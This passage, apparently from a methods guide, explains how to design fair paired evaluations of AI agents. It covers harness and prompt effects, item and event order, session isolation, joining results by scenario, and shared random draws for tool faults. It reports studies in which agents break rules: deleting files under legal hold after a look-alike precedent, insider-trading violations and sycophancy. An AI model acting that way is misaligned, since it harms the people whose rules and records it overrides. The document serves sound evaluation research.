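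Particular pairings of model and harness can still show large effects, and the direction depends on the model. OpenCode, which did worst with Qwen3.8-27B, solved 14 percentage points more of the hard tasks than mini-SWE-agent when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and it kept this lead in a second run. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's success rate ranged from 69.8% to 92.3% across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varied by no more than one point. In Yao, Tan and colleagues' *Harness-Bench* (2026), average scores varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across seven harnesses for nine of the ten models, but by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap over 274 tasks.

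Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking of models. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search assistant to otherwise identical software reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

There is less evidence about rule-breaking, the outcome in the running example. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking conduct rules under five harnesses, with 156 cases per combination. Pooled compliance rates were close, from 87.3% to 92.1%. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first when a second agent reviewed its work (93.6%) and last when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). However, the overall test for whether harness effects differ between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

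A harness can also make an agent look safe by preventing it from acting. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved a safety benchmark to a shared harness with a more reliable format for tool calls. The share of safe interactions fell 10.2 points to 21.0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 14.4 points to 22.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. They read the trajectories and suggest that more of the agents' actions now worked, including the unsafe ones. A comparison of violation rates should therefore also report how often tool calls failed in each arm.

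Together, these studies suggest that swapping one mature harness for another usually changes little, but nobody can tell in advance which pairings are exceptions. One fixed harness is enough for comparing models, provided the report names the harness and limits its conclusions to it. Repeating at least one arm unchanged shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

### Does the exact wording matter?

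Evaluators freeze the wording because small edits can change a model's behaviour, sometimes by a lot. Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* describes a test in which a model has the chance to commit insider trading. Paraphrasing sentences or changing the formatting moved three models' violation rates from 0% to between 70% and 88%. Ranges like this grow with the number of wordings tried, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical edit. Even so, an evaluator who happened to choose a wording with a 0% rate would have reported that the model never broke the law.

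*AfriSyCo* (2026) measured sycophancy as how much an assertive user sways a model's answer. The effect averaged 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points under three kinds of wording, and ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 points across models. In a separate check in the Twi language, a paraphrase cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the user's answer from 70.8% to 4.2%.

Models react differently to the same wording, so its effect does not cancel out of a paired comparison. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews earlier work on this. In one study, agreement between models on which prompts worked best was weak (0.238, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Another found that the best templates did not carry over even between models of the same family.

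Other studies find smaller effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran 15 models under three prompts. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate under every prompt, and most changes in rank were among models with nearly equal scores. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring, which rejects correct answers in unexpected formats. When a language model graded the answers, scores varied less and rankings were more consistent.

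Rigid scoring is less likely to explain results like Aithos', where the model breaks the law in some cases and not in others. The MÖVE result is reassuring for models that are far apart, but comparing two strong models or two similar policies is often like comparing models in the middle of its ranking, where the choice of prompt can decide the order.

### One wording for all models, or one for each?

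The main objection to freezing a prompt is that the same text can favor some models over others. If the evaluators developed the prompt while working with one model, it probably suits that model. Other models may do worse because of the wording, and freezing keeps this disadvantage in every run.

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models on eight datasets, first with one default prompt and then with instructions that an automatic optimiser had adapted to each model. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The mean tau was 0.23. On GSM8K, the best model changed from B to D (the paper does not name the models). But the ranking hardly changed on a task of sorting user requests, where tau was 0.95.

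The study shows that tuning can change which model comes first, but the mean may overstate how often. Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimiser once per model and dataset, so chance in the search could explain some of the reordering. With only five models, a few swaps between models with close scores also lower tau considerably. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used a different method and also found that rankings changed. Scoring each of six models under its best prompt raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks.

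The objection is weaker when two policies run on one model, because both arms share most of the text. But the wording of the policies can still affect the comparison. If a team spent a month revising policy B and copied policy A from an old manual, the difference in results reflects the drafting as well as the rules.

The first of three main replies is to use several wordings and treat them as a sample. Evaluators write, say, five versions of the prompt before the comparison, run every arm under all five and average the results. This estimates how the models compare across wordings of that kind and shows how much the difference depends on the wording.

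Results from a few wordings support only a weak generalisation to others. *AfriSyCo* found an average effect of 30.4 points, with an interval from 20.7 to 42.0 after accounting for the sampling of both its 100 questions and its three wordings. The paper warns that three wordings are too few to extend this result to other prompts. A rough calculation that treats the three effects as a random sample from many possible wordings gives a much wider interval. Their standard deviation is 11.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 11.3/√3 = 6.5 points. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from about 2 to 58 points.

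Testing every scenario with five wordings would raise the running example from 72 runs to 360. Evaluators can instead give each scenario its own wording and use that wording in all six arms. This keeps the comparison paired and the total at 72 runs, and the result no longer depends on one phrasing. However, the evaluators can't separate the effect of a wording from the effect of its scenario.

The second reply is to freeze the tuning procedure instead of the prompt. Every model starts from the same text and gets the same optimiser, examples and number of attempts. The evaluators then freeze each model's tuned prompt and test it on new scenarios. This shows which model does best after a fixed amount of adaptation, which is useful to a company that will tune its prompts anyway. Sadjoli and colleagues gave each model eight rounds of three steps, with five examples per step. But the same budget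 may not help every model equally. Their optimiser made some models worse, and in one case a second method they tried produced no new prompt.

Tuning prompts more for some models than for others is worse than not tuning them at all. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the leaderboard. A developer who polishes the prompt for their own model can give it the same advantage without meaning to.

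Testing on new scenarios matters because the option that scores best on one set of tasks owes part of its lead to luck. In *Harness-Bench*, the share of tasks a single model completed in full varied by up to 13.5 points across harnesses. When Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others, the gain over one shared harness was only 2.5 to 2.7 points, and average scores hardly changed.

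When the outcome being measured is rule-breaking, evaluators should also lock the policy text during tuning and let the optimiser change only the words around it. Otherwise, an optimiser that rewards completed tasks may weaken the rules that prevent completion, and the arms will no longer have the same policy.

The third reply is to report results under both the shared and the tuned prompts. If the models rank in the same order under both, the objection is much weaker. If the order differs, the better choice of model depends on whether the user will tune the prompt.

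| What the evaluators freeze | Question it answers | Runs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | Which model does better with exactly this text? | 72 |
| Five wordings | Which does better on average across wordings like these? | 360 |
| One tuning procedure | Which does better after this much tuning? | 72, plus tuning |
| One wording and one tuning procedure | Does tuning change the answer? | 144, plus tuning |

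The right question depends on what the comparison is for. *State of What Art?*, an early argument for using several prompts, found that models based on LLaMA matched models based on T5 under each model's best instruction but did worse on average across instructions. A company that is replacing the model in a finished product and keeping the prompt needs the first row of the table. The second row is the better default for a claim that one model follows rules better than another, because that claim isn't about any one text.

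### Replies that depend on the agent

Evaluators can freeze everything an agent reads before its first action. After that, much of what it reads depends on what it does. If one agent asks a simulated customer for an order number and another asks for a receipt, they should get different answers. Evaluators can freeze the simulated customer's instructions, model and settings, but not the conversation.

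Runs that start identically can drift apart when each response becomes part of the next prompt. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. The experiment had no simulated user, and most of the results come from one small model, so the figure does not apply directly to customer conversations.

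Writing the replies in advance removes one source of this variation, and *PropensityBench* did so for its simulated managers. Fixed replies suit messages that don't depend on what the agent says or does, such as a manager's reminder of a deadline. But a simulated customer with fixed replies may answer a question the agent never asked. As a compromise, the customer's replies can come from a lookup table, so that the customer gives the saved order number whenever the agent asks for it, however the agent words the question.

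Tools raise the same problem when they use live information. For their *UniACE* comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran web-search tasks on both the live web and saved pages. Qwen3-30B-A3B succeeded on 24.5% of tasks with live pages and 59.0% with saved ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded on 71.0% with live pages and 78.5% with saved ones, so saving the pages cut the gap between the models from 46.5 points to 19.5.

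That change can't be attributed to the web's instability alone, because the saved collection also gave the agents cleaner material and fewer irrelevant pages. The researchers had built it from the benchmark's official sources and checked it by hand. A saved collection gives every arm the same page for the same request, but it may lack the pages an agent requests when it takes an unexpected route. Evaluators should log requests the collection couldn't answer and count them by arm, because one arm may have more of them than another.

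## Keeping order the same across arms

Arms that get the same scenarios and the same text may still get them in a different order, and order alone can change what a model does. The order can differ among the items in a prompt, the events in a scenario, the scenarios in a session, and the runs over the days or weeks of the experiment. Saving a prompt fixes only the order of the items within it.

### Items inside a prompt

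Many prompts contain lists of worked examples, tool descriptions, rules or answer options. A language model processes a prompt as one sequence, so reordering a list changes the prompt even if every word stays the same.

Verma tested this with worked examples. Qwen3-8B answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions five times, after the same five examples in five different orders.

| Order of the examples | Correct answers |
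|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 35.8% |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 0 | 48.0% |
| 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 | 51.0% |
| 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 68.9% |
| 4, 1, 3, 0, 2 | 69.8% |

The scores span 34.0 percentage points. The examples' original order, which many evaluators would use by default, scored worst. Both of the best orders start with example 4, but five of the 120 possible orders are too few to tell whether that is a coincidence. Verma draws no conclusion about the typical size of the effect or about other models. Scoring may also explain part of the spread. In a separate test, an unsuitable method of reading Qwen3-14B's answers cut its MMLU score from 77.2% to 21.1%, so an order that changed the form of Qwen3-8B's answers could have lowered its score too. Whatever the cause, an arm given the worst order would look far weaker than an arm given the best.

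The order of answer options also matters. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, asking each item separately. Each model gave the same answer across three identical runs on at least 84% of items. When the five answer options came in their original, reversed and shuffled orders, this share fell to 54% for the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-405B, and to 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect may be smaller for current models on factual tasks, because these models date from 2024 or earlier and questions about one's own personality have no correct answer.

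Saving the order along with the text makes it possible to use the same order in every arm of a comparison. A hash of the full prompt will change if the list's order changes, which can happen when the harness builds the list automatically, for example from the files in a folder. If policy B adds a rule at the top of the list, every other rule moves down one place, so the arms differ in the positions of the existing rules as well as in the added rule. Adding the rule at the end leaves the others where they were.

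### Events inside a scenario

An agent's earlier decisions become part of what it reads later, so one event can change how it handles the next. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* measured this in agents that work through a queue of ten requests, such as deleting old files or paying refunds. The seventh item is restricted, for example a file under a legal hold, and the agent must not act on it. The third is either an ordinary file or a look-alike. The look-alike has the same kind of marking as the restricted file, but the legal department has lifted its hold, so deleting it is correct. The two versions of the queue are otherwise identical, and code checks whether the agent called the deletion tool on the restricted file.

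All 13 open models in the study broke the rule more often after a look-alike, and the rise was statistically significant in 11. The table gives the violation rates for five of the models.

| Model | After an ordinary item | After a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.0% | 0.3% |

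The table shows each model at the sampling settings that gave the largest effect, so it overstates the effect at typical settings. The effect itself is well established, since the 95% interval was above zero in all 17 repeats of the experiment across seven of the models.

The experiment changed which item came third, but it also shows what would happen if the same ten items came in another order. Because the agent sees one item at a time, it would reach the restricted file with the same kind of history as in the ordinary version if the look-alike came ninth and an ordinary file came third. Moving the look-alike from ninth to third should therefore raise Nemotron's violation rate from about 5% to about 53%.

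To find the cause, the researchers edited the agents' histories. When they replaced the recorded deletion of the look-alike with a decision to skip it, the models became more likely to skip the restricted file too. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. The agents therefore seem to copy their decision from the similar item instead of checking the new one. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, but it also gives the agent the answer it is supposed to work out for itself. Placing several ordinary items between the similar ones did not eliminate the effect.

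Evaluators should therefore write the order of events into the scenario and tie each event to a point in the task. If a manager's message arrives after ten minutes, a fast agent may already have dealt with the restricted file, while a slow one reads the message first. A message that arrives just before item seven reaches both at the same point. Some agents choose their own order, such as when they open the files in a folder. That choice is part of their behaviour, so evaluators can log it, or present the files one at a time if the order has to match.

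### Scenarios within a session

If an agent keeps its conversation or memory from one scenario to the next, earlier scenarios can influence later ones. Surveys have the same problem. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was honest and 60% said Gore was. Among people asked about Gore first, 68% said he was honest and 57% said Clinton was. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question, but by only 3 points in answers to the second.

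Language models differ in how strongly earlier answers affect them. Sandhan and colleagues also ran their questionnaire as one continuous conversation, with the questions shuffled, grouped by personality trait, or rotating through the traits. The personality profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted noticeably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together.

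A second experiment suggests why. The researchers falsified the history to show the model choosing the neutral option for every earlier question. The models had originally chosen it for only two or three of the 120 questions. With the false history, the two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35, and Gemini and Llama chose it almost every time. Asking all four models the same questions in the same order would not make the comparison fair, because order influences Gemini and Llama much more.

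A small check can easily miss such effects. Kang asked Qwen3-4B pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders, keeping its first answer in the conversation, and swapped the labels that stood for yes and no. When asked directly, the model was almost certain of its answers in 17 of 18 pairs. Order can move a rating from 50% to 57% in a group of people, but a model that is almost certain tends either to give the same answer or to switch completely. A dozen scenarios may therefore show no change even if a thirteenth would. Swapping the labels also changed several of Kang's results, so a preference for a label can be mistaken for an effect of order.

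The simplest remedy is to start every scenario in a new session with an empty memory. A new chat window may not be enough. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, opened a new chat for every test but could not rule out that the websites carried information over from earlier chats. Isolation is easier through an API, because the harness controls what it sends.

When the agent's memory is part of the product and evaluators want to test the agent with it, they can run the scenarios in two opposite orders, which researchers call counterbalancing. This helps, for example, under one of the mechanisms Kang analyses, in which the second answer repeats the first with probability r and is otherwise the answer the respondent would have given without the first question. Suppose an agent behaves this way with r = 0.25, and that scenario X alone leads to a violation 80% of the time and scenario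 Y alone 20% of the time. If Y comes second, its violation rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

| Order | Violations in X | Violations in Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| X, then Y | 80% | 35% | 57.5% |
| Y, then X | 65% | 20% | 42.5% |
| Mean of both orders | 72.5% | 27.5% | 50% |

Using both orders gives the correct average only if repetition is equally strong in each, so that the errors cancel. Even then, the two scenarios look more alike than they are. Each arm also needs its own copy of the memory.

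### Runs over time

Even isolated runs take place at different times, and conditions can change between them. A provider may update its software, a website that the agent uses may change, and human graders may become stricter or more tired. The other requests a server handles at the same moment can also affect a model's output. If one arm runs before another, the measured difference between the arms includes the effects of these changes.

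Sato tested whether two models would keep following a coding rule, to store money as whole cents, after an unrelated request. All ten tests of Claude Sonnet 5 came before all ten tests of ChatGPT 5.5, so a change in the websites, or in how Sato judged the answers, would look like a difference between the models. Sato therefore reports no comparison between them and advises anyone repeating the study to randomise or counterbalance the order.

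The results show how hard such data are to interpret. The rule survived in every test that Sato could judge. Sato couldn't judge four tests, all of them Claude's. In two, Claude said it had kept the rule but didn't show the code, which may well be a trait of the model. The other two had defective records, which could just as easily be due to a problem with the earlier tests.

Running the arms close together avoids most of this. Suppose that halfway through the running example, an update raises every arm's violation rate by 10 percentage points. If all the policy A runs come before the policy B runs, B will look 10 points worse even if the policies have the same effect. If each scenario's A and B runs are consecutive, the update can fall between them in at most one of a model's 12 pairs, so D shifts by less than one point.

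Shuffling the runs works in a similar way. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared coding agents that start work immediately with agents that first write a plan without seeing the problem they have to fix. At each of two token budgets, each method had 240 runs, covering 40 tasks with two models and three repeats. The researchers shuffled the order of all 480 runs within each budget, so gradual changes should affect both methods about equally.

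Even with the shuffling, order could affect the comparison between the two budgets if one set of runs came after the other. The agents that started immediately provide a check on this. They used far fewer tokens than either budget allowed, so the larger budget should have made little difference to them, and they solved 143 of 240 tasks both times. The agents that planned first improved from 87 to 123. A general change in the models or the testing conditions would probably have affected both methods.

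When evaluators have to add an arm after the others have finished, they can rerun an old arm on the same day as the new one. Karim and Keon (2026) did this in *Explore or Confirm?*, a study of how agents divide a limited number of simulated lab measurements between new candidates and repeat tests. After the main runs, they found two flaws in their prompts. Comparing corrected prompts with the original runs would have mixed the effect of the new wording with any change in the models since then, so they reran the original prompts on the same day as the corrected ones.

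In the rerun, the share of measurements used for repeat tests changed by at most 1.1 percentage points in each of six combinations of model and prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one corrected prompt lowered the share from 94.4% to 89.8%, while the original prompt gave 94.3% on the same day. Karim and Keon therefore attribute the drop to the prompt's wording.

The rerun matters more when the effect is small. With one corrected prompt, Opus 4.7's share was 0.6 points higher than in the original runs but 1.7 points higher than in the same-day rerun. A comparison with the original runs alone would have missed most of that difference, although 1.7 points may itself be chance. A rerun also compares only two dates, so it can't show whether something changed in between and then changed back. A small change in this study doesn't mean other services are equally stable.

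### Preserving the order or randomising it

Giving every arm the same order ensures that the arms receive the same test. But the effect of the order cancels out of the comparison only if it is equally large in every arm. Suppose that switching from order 1 to order 2 raises the violation rate by a points in arm A and by b points in arm B. Then

D(order 2) = D(order 1) + (b − a).

If the switch adds 10 points to both arms, D stays the same. The results for the look-alike queues show what happens when the effects differ:

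| Item in third place | GLM-4.7-Flash | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Nemotron minus GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 5.5% | −16.9 points |
| Look-alike | 32.8% | 52.9% | +20.1 points |

Here a is 10.4 points and b is 47.5, so D changes by 37 points. Even with correct pairing, an evaluator would conclude that Nemotron is safer if the look-alike came late in the queue for both models, but that GLM is safer if it came early for both. The two models may have used different sampling settings, so the table is better evidence about the effect of order than about which model is safer.

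Drawing a new random order for every run makes the comparison fair on average, but with only 12 runs per arm, one arm can easily get the harder order more often. If two arms both use Nemotron with the same prompt, but one gets the look-alike early in eight scenarios and the other in four, their expected violation rates still differ by 4/12 × 47.5 = 15.8 points.

A better approach is to use the same order for all arms within a scenario and vary the order between scenarios. Then no arm gets a harder set of orders than another, and the result doesn't depend on a single order.

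The most thorough version of this design runs every case in every order. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with two Llama models in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. Four AI agents, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assessed each loan application in turn. Each agent read the opinions of those before it, and the last one decided. The researchers ran the same 5,760 invented applications through all 24 orders of the roles with the Llama models, and through eight of the orders with a Qwen model.

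| Model | Orders | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 80.7% |

Across all 24 orders, the two Llama models' approval rates differ by only 2.3 points on average. But the small model's rate was at least 35 points below the large model's in the order where the small model approved the fewest applications, and at least 2 points above it in the order where the small model approved the most. A study that used only one order could therefore have found either model more likely to approve. Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models are more sensitive to order, but their results don't support this for the approval rate, which has a much narrower range across orders for the larger Llama model.

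One fixed order is still the right choice when the product always uses that order. A bank whose risk manager always goes last should test that order, because the average over 24 orders describes a system the bank doesn't use. Varying the order, like varying the wording, suits broader claims.

### A plan for the running example

Testing all 24 orders of four items would raise the running example from 72 runs to 1,728. A cheaper plan keeps the total at 72:

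1. Write two orders for each scenario, for example with the look-alike before the restricted item and after it.
2. Randomly choose six scenarios to use the first order and six to use the second. Use the chosen order in all six arms.
3. Treat each scenario as a block and run its six arms close together in time.
4. Rotate the arms so that each one runs first, second, third and so on in exactly two of the 12 blocks.
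5. Shuffle the blocks, and save the event order, the position in the block and the start time with every run.

Rotating the arms is safer than randomizing their positions. If a coin toss decided whether A or B ran first in each of 12 pairs, there would be about a 15% chance that one of them went first at least nine times.

The plan gives a fair average over the two orders, but it can't precisely measure the effect of order because each order is used for only six scenarios, and the two sets contain different scenarios. Running every scenario in both orders, for a total of 144 runs, would measure the effect precisely. The plan also doesn't control the order in which the environment makes its random draws. Controlling that order requires a separate method once the agents' actions diverge.

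Saving the start times lets the evaluators look for changes that affected only one arm. If a provider updates one model family halfway through, running the arms together won't cancel the effect, but the evaluators may see that family's results shift between the earlier and later blocks while the others stay the same.

### Joining the results by scenario

After the runs, the evaluators should use a scenario identifier, never the row in a file, to match each scenario's result under policy A with its result under policy B. Shuffled runs don't finish in scenario order, and even sorted files can be in different orders. If one program sorts the 12 scenarios as numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) and another sorts them as text (1, 10, 11, 12, 2, 3 and so on), only the first row will match.

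Suppose an agent breaks the rule in scenarios 1 to 4 under policy A and in scenarios 1 to 6 under policy B. Joining the two sorted files by row gives a very different picture from joining them by identifier:

| | Joined by identifier | Joined by row |
|---|---|---|
| Violation under both policies | 4 | 1 |
| Violation only under A | 0 | 3 |
| Violation only under B | 2 | 5 |
| No violation under either | 6 | 3 |
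| Difference, D | +2/12 | +2/12 |

The mistake doesn't change D, because each policy's total stays the same, so checking the overall scores won't reveal it. It does increase the number of scenarios where the policies give different results, from two to eight, and any analysis that relies on the pairs will be wrong. One warning sign is that scenarios that are hard under one policy don't tend to be hard under the other. This can also happen in correctly matched data, so it is a reason to check the join but doesn't prove there is an error.

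A missing run causes a similar problem. Karim and Keon matched their results by the random seed that identified each simulated campaign. For DeepSeek V3.1, one comparison has 180 pairs instead of the planned 181. Matching by seed loses only one pair when a campaign is missing, but matching by row would mismatch every pair after the gap.

The identifier must also refer to the same test in both files. Seed 7 in one simulated world is a different test from seed 7 in another, so Karim and Keon did not pair runs from different worlds.

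In the running example, the scenario, model family and policy together identify each run, along with a repeat number if runs are repeated. Before joining the files, the evaluators should check that each combination appears only once in each file, because a scenario that appears twice in both would produce four rows in the joined file. They should also list the runs that have no partner, since some programs drop these without a warning. Finally, they can check that both runs in every pair have the same starting-state hash, which will catch a wrong match even if someone has mislabelled a scenario.

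## Sharing random events between arms when trajectories diverge

Some scenarios include chance events while the agent works, such as a payment tool timing out or a search returning an outdated record. If the payment tool fails only under policy B, B can look worse than policy A just because it was unlucky. Evaluators can remove much of this luck by giving each arm the same random draws for the same events, a technique simulation researchers call *common random numbers*. A failure in one arm then also occurs in the other, so its effect tends to cancel out of the difference between their results.

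*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studied a small language model that handled customer requests with thirteen simulated tools. When each call had a 25% chance of a fault, about three quarters of runs had at least one fault. Common random numbers can match these faults across arms, but they do not control the randomness in the model's word sampling.

### Why reusing a seed is not enough

Programs usually take random numbers from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed list. Each request takes the next number on the list. Two runs with the same seed therefore have the same list, but they use each number for the same purpose only as long as they make the same requests in the same order.

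Suppose a tool call fails when its draw is below 0.25, and the seed gives the list 0.62, 0.48, 0.10, 0.91, 0.73. Policy B tells the agent to read the returns policy before it issues a refund, and policy A does not. If the agent never retries, the calls use the list like this:

| Tool call | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.62, works | 0.62, works |
| Read the returns policy | not called | 0.48, works |
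| Issue the refund | 0.48, works | 0.10, fails |
| Email the receipt | 0.10, fails | 0.91, works |
| Close the ticket | 0.91, works | 0.73, works |

The extra call in arm B uses up the draw that the refund gets in arm A, so every later call gets a different draw. If the refund then fails in arm B and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, the evaluators may record a violation under B and none under A, even though policy B did not make the refund tool any less reliable.

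*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated epidemics. In its example, the first draw determines whether person 1 catches a disease, the second sets the incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 catches it. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program doesn't draw an incubation time, so person 2 gets the second draw instead of the third. Person 2 may then fall ill in one run and stay healthy in the other, although nothing in the model connects the two people.

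Shifted draws leave D correct on average, because each arm still has failures at the right rate over many seeds. However, the difference within one scenario mixes the policy's effect with differences in random events, so the estimate can lose the precision that sharing was supposed to add.

Sharing a seed between arms can give a noisier comparison than using separate seeds. Suppose the seed picks one of the first five calls at random to fail, and the refund is the second call in arm A and the third in arm B. The refund fails in a fifth of runs in each arm, but never in both arms of a pair. The difference in refund failures within a pair then has a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.32 if each arm had its own seed.

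### Tying each draw to an event

Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to compute each draw from the seed and a label for the event:

draw = g(seed, event identifier).

The function g always returns the same number for the same inputs, no matter how many draws came before. In the refund example, the identifier could be "issue refund, order 1138, attempt 1". The harness can combine this text with the seed, compute a SHA-256 hash, and scale the result to a number between 0 and 1. The first attempt at this refund then gets the same draw in both arms. Reading the returns policy has its own draw, which arm A never uses.

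An older partial remedy gives each type of event a separate list of random numbers. With one list per tool, reading the returns policy no longer shifts the draws for refunds, but an extra refund call still shifts the draws for later refunds. *Taming Randomness in Agent-Based Models using Common Random Numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solved this for simulated populations. It gave each type of decision its own list, moved every list to a known position at each time step, and gave each person a fixed place in each list.

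Some environments change on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent does. If a simulated market price moves once per step, "price, step 7" is a good identifier for that random event. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) runs every method it compares on the same 300 seeds per environment, and each seed fixes the starting state and the noise at every step. Step numbers work less well for tool failures, because at step 7 the agent may be issuing a refund in one arm and sending an email in the other.

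### Choosing the identifiers

An identifier needs enough detail to distinguish events that should have independent random outcomes. If it omitted the attempt number, a refund that fails once would fail on every retry, which would be right for a lasting outage but wrong for a brief timeout.

An event's identifier should also leave out anything the policy can change without changing the event itself. For example, including a call's position in the run would bring back the original problem. Sakib listed the use of call position as a defect in the first version of the simulated tools. The final version identifies an event by the tool, the record it acts on, and the number of times that combination has occurred. It ignores free text, such as the reason an agent gives for a refund, so rewording a request doesn't produce a new draw.

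Record numbers can cause the same trouble. If an agent in arm B opens an extra support ticket, the next ticket may be number 502 in that arm and 501 in the other. Buffalo and colleagues had this problem with simulated births, so they derive a child's identifier from its parent's identifier and the order of birth. Similarly, the harness can identify a ticket by the customer's number and the ticket's place among that customer's tickets.

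Evaluators sometimes have to decide which events count as the same in both arms. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who has an appointment with one nurse in one simulation and a different nurse in the other. The simulations should use the same random draw for infection if the chance of infection is tied to the appointment, and different draws if it is tied to the particular patient and nurse. A similar choice arises when an agent searches for a customer by name in one arm and by email in the other. A failure of the whole customer database should affect both searches, so its identifier should name the database. A fault in the email search alone needs an identifier that names that tool.

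Arms with equal draws can still get different results. In Sakib's simulator, a rate limit blocks further calls until the agent has waited long enough, so an agent that waits and one that keeps trying can get different responses after the same initial fault. The agents' actions cause those later differences, so the comparison should include them. An event that happens in only one arm has no counterpart in the other, but its draw no longer affects the draws for other events.

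### Testing for misalignment with a placebo

Buffalo and colleagues suggest testing a simulation with a vaccine whose efficacy is zero. The vaccine changes nobody's risk, but the program makes an extra random draw for each recipient to check whether it worked. If the results differ from those of a run without the vaccine, the draws have shifted. Identical results do not prove that the draws match, because different draws can lead to the same outcome.

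Evaluators can run a similar test on a harness by replacing the language model with a script, so that the model's randomness can't affect the result. The script makes a fixed series of tool calls, then repeats the series from the same start with one harmless call added. The original calls should succeed or fail as before. In the refund example, adding a call near the start would move the failure from the email to the refund, which would reveal the problem. The test would miss the problem if every draw on the list were above 0.25.

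A stricter test compares the draws themselves. The harness logs each event's identifier and draw, and the evaluators confirm that any identifier found in two arms of a scenario has the same draw in both. They can also run this check on the real trajectories. However, it doesn't detect poorly chosen identifiers. If the two customer searches should share an outage but have separate identifiers, the log will show no mismatch.

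### How much precision sharing adds

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured the gain from shared seeds in a simulated economy with 100 households. A government learned to set taxes, either with or without the option of paying everyone a basic income. Sharma trained and tested both versions on the same 22 seeds, making 44 runs for each of three government goals. The table shows the correlation between the two versions' results across seeds, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

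| Government's goal | Correlation in output per person | Correlation in wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raise output | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Balance output and equality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

If results have the same variance in both arms and a correlation of r between them, one paired run estimates the difference between the arms as precisely as 1/(1 − r) independent runs. That is about three runs at the lowest correlation in the table and more than 100 at the highest.

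When the government balanced output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for extreme inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma analysed the runs as pairs, and −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated them as independent. Both intervals come from the same 44 runs, but ignoring the pairs made the interval 4.6 times as wide. An independent analysis would need about 21 times as many runs to match the paired precision. When the government's goal was to raise output, even the paired interval for the change in wealth inequality included zero, running from −0.054 to 0.006.

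The gain will probably be smaller for language-model agents. Sharma suggests that each seed led the government towards one of a few kinds of tax system, and that adding a basic income rarely changed which one. If so, much of the benefit would come from giving both versions the same start. In the running example, the saved scenarios already provide the same start, so shared draws can only remove luck that arises later.

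Klein and colleagues used the same seeds with and without matching the events, so their results show what matching adds to reusing a seed. In their simulation of a programme that prevents deaths from bleeding after childbirth, matching gave the same precision on maternal deaths with one thirty-eighth as many simulations when the programme reached 10% of women, and with a third as many when it reached 90%. In a simulation of HIV prevention, matching gave a 24-fold reduction in the runs needed to estimate infections averted after 5 years, but only a 1.4-fold reduction after 50 years.

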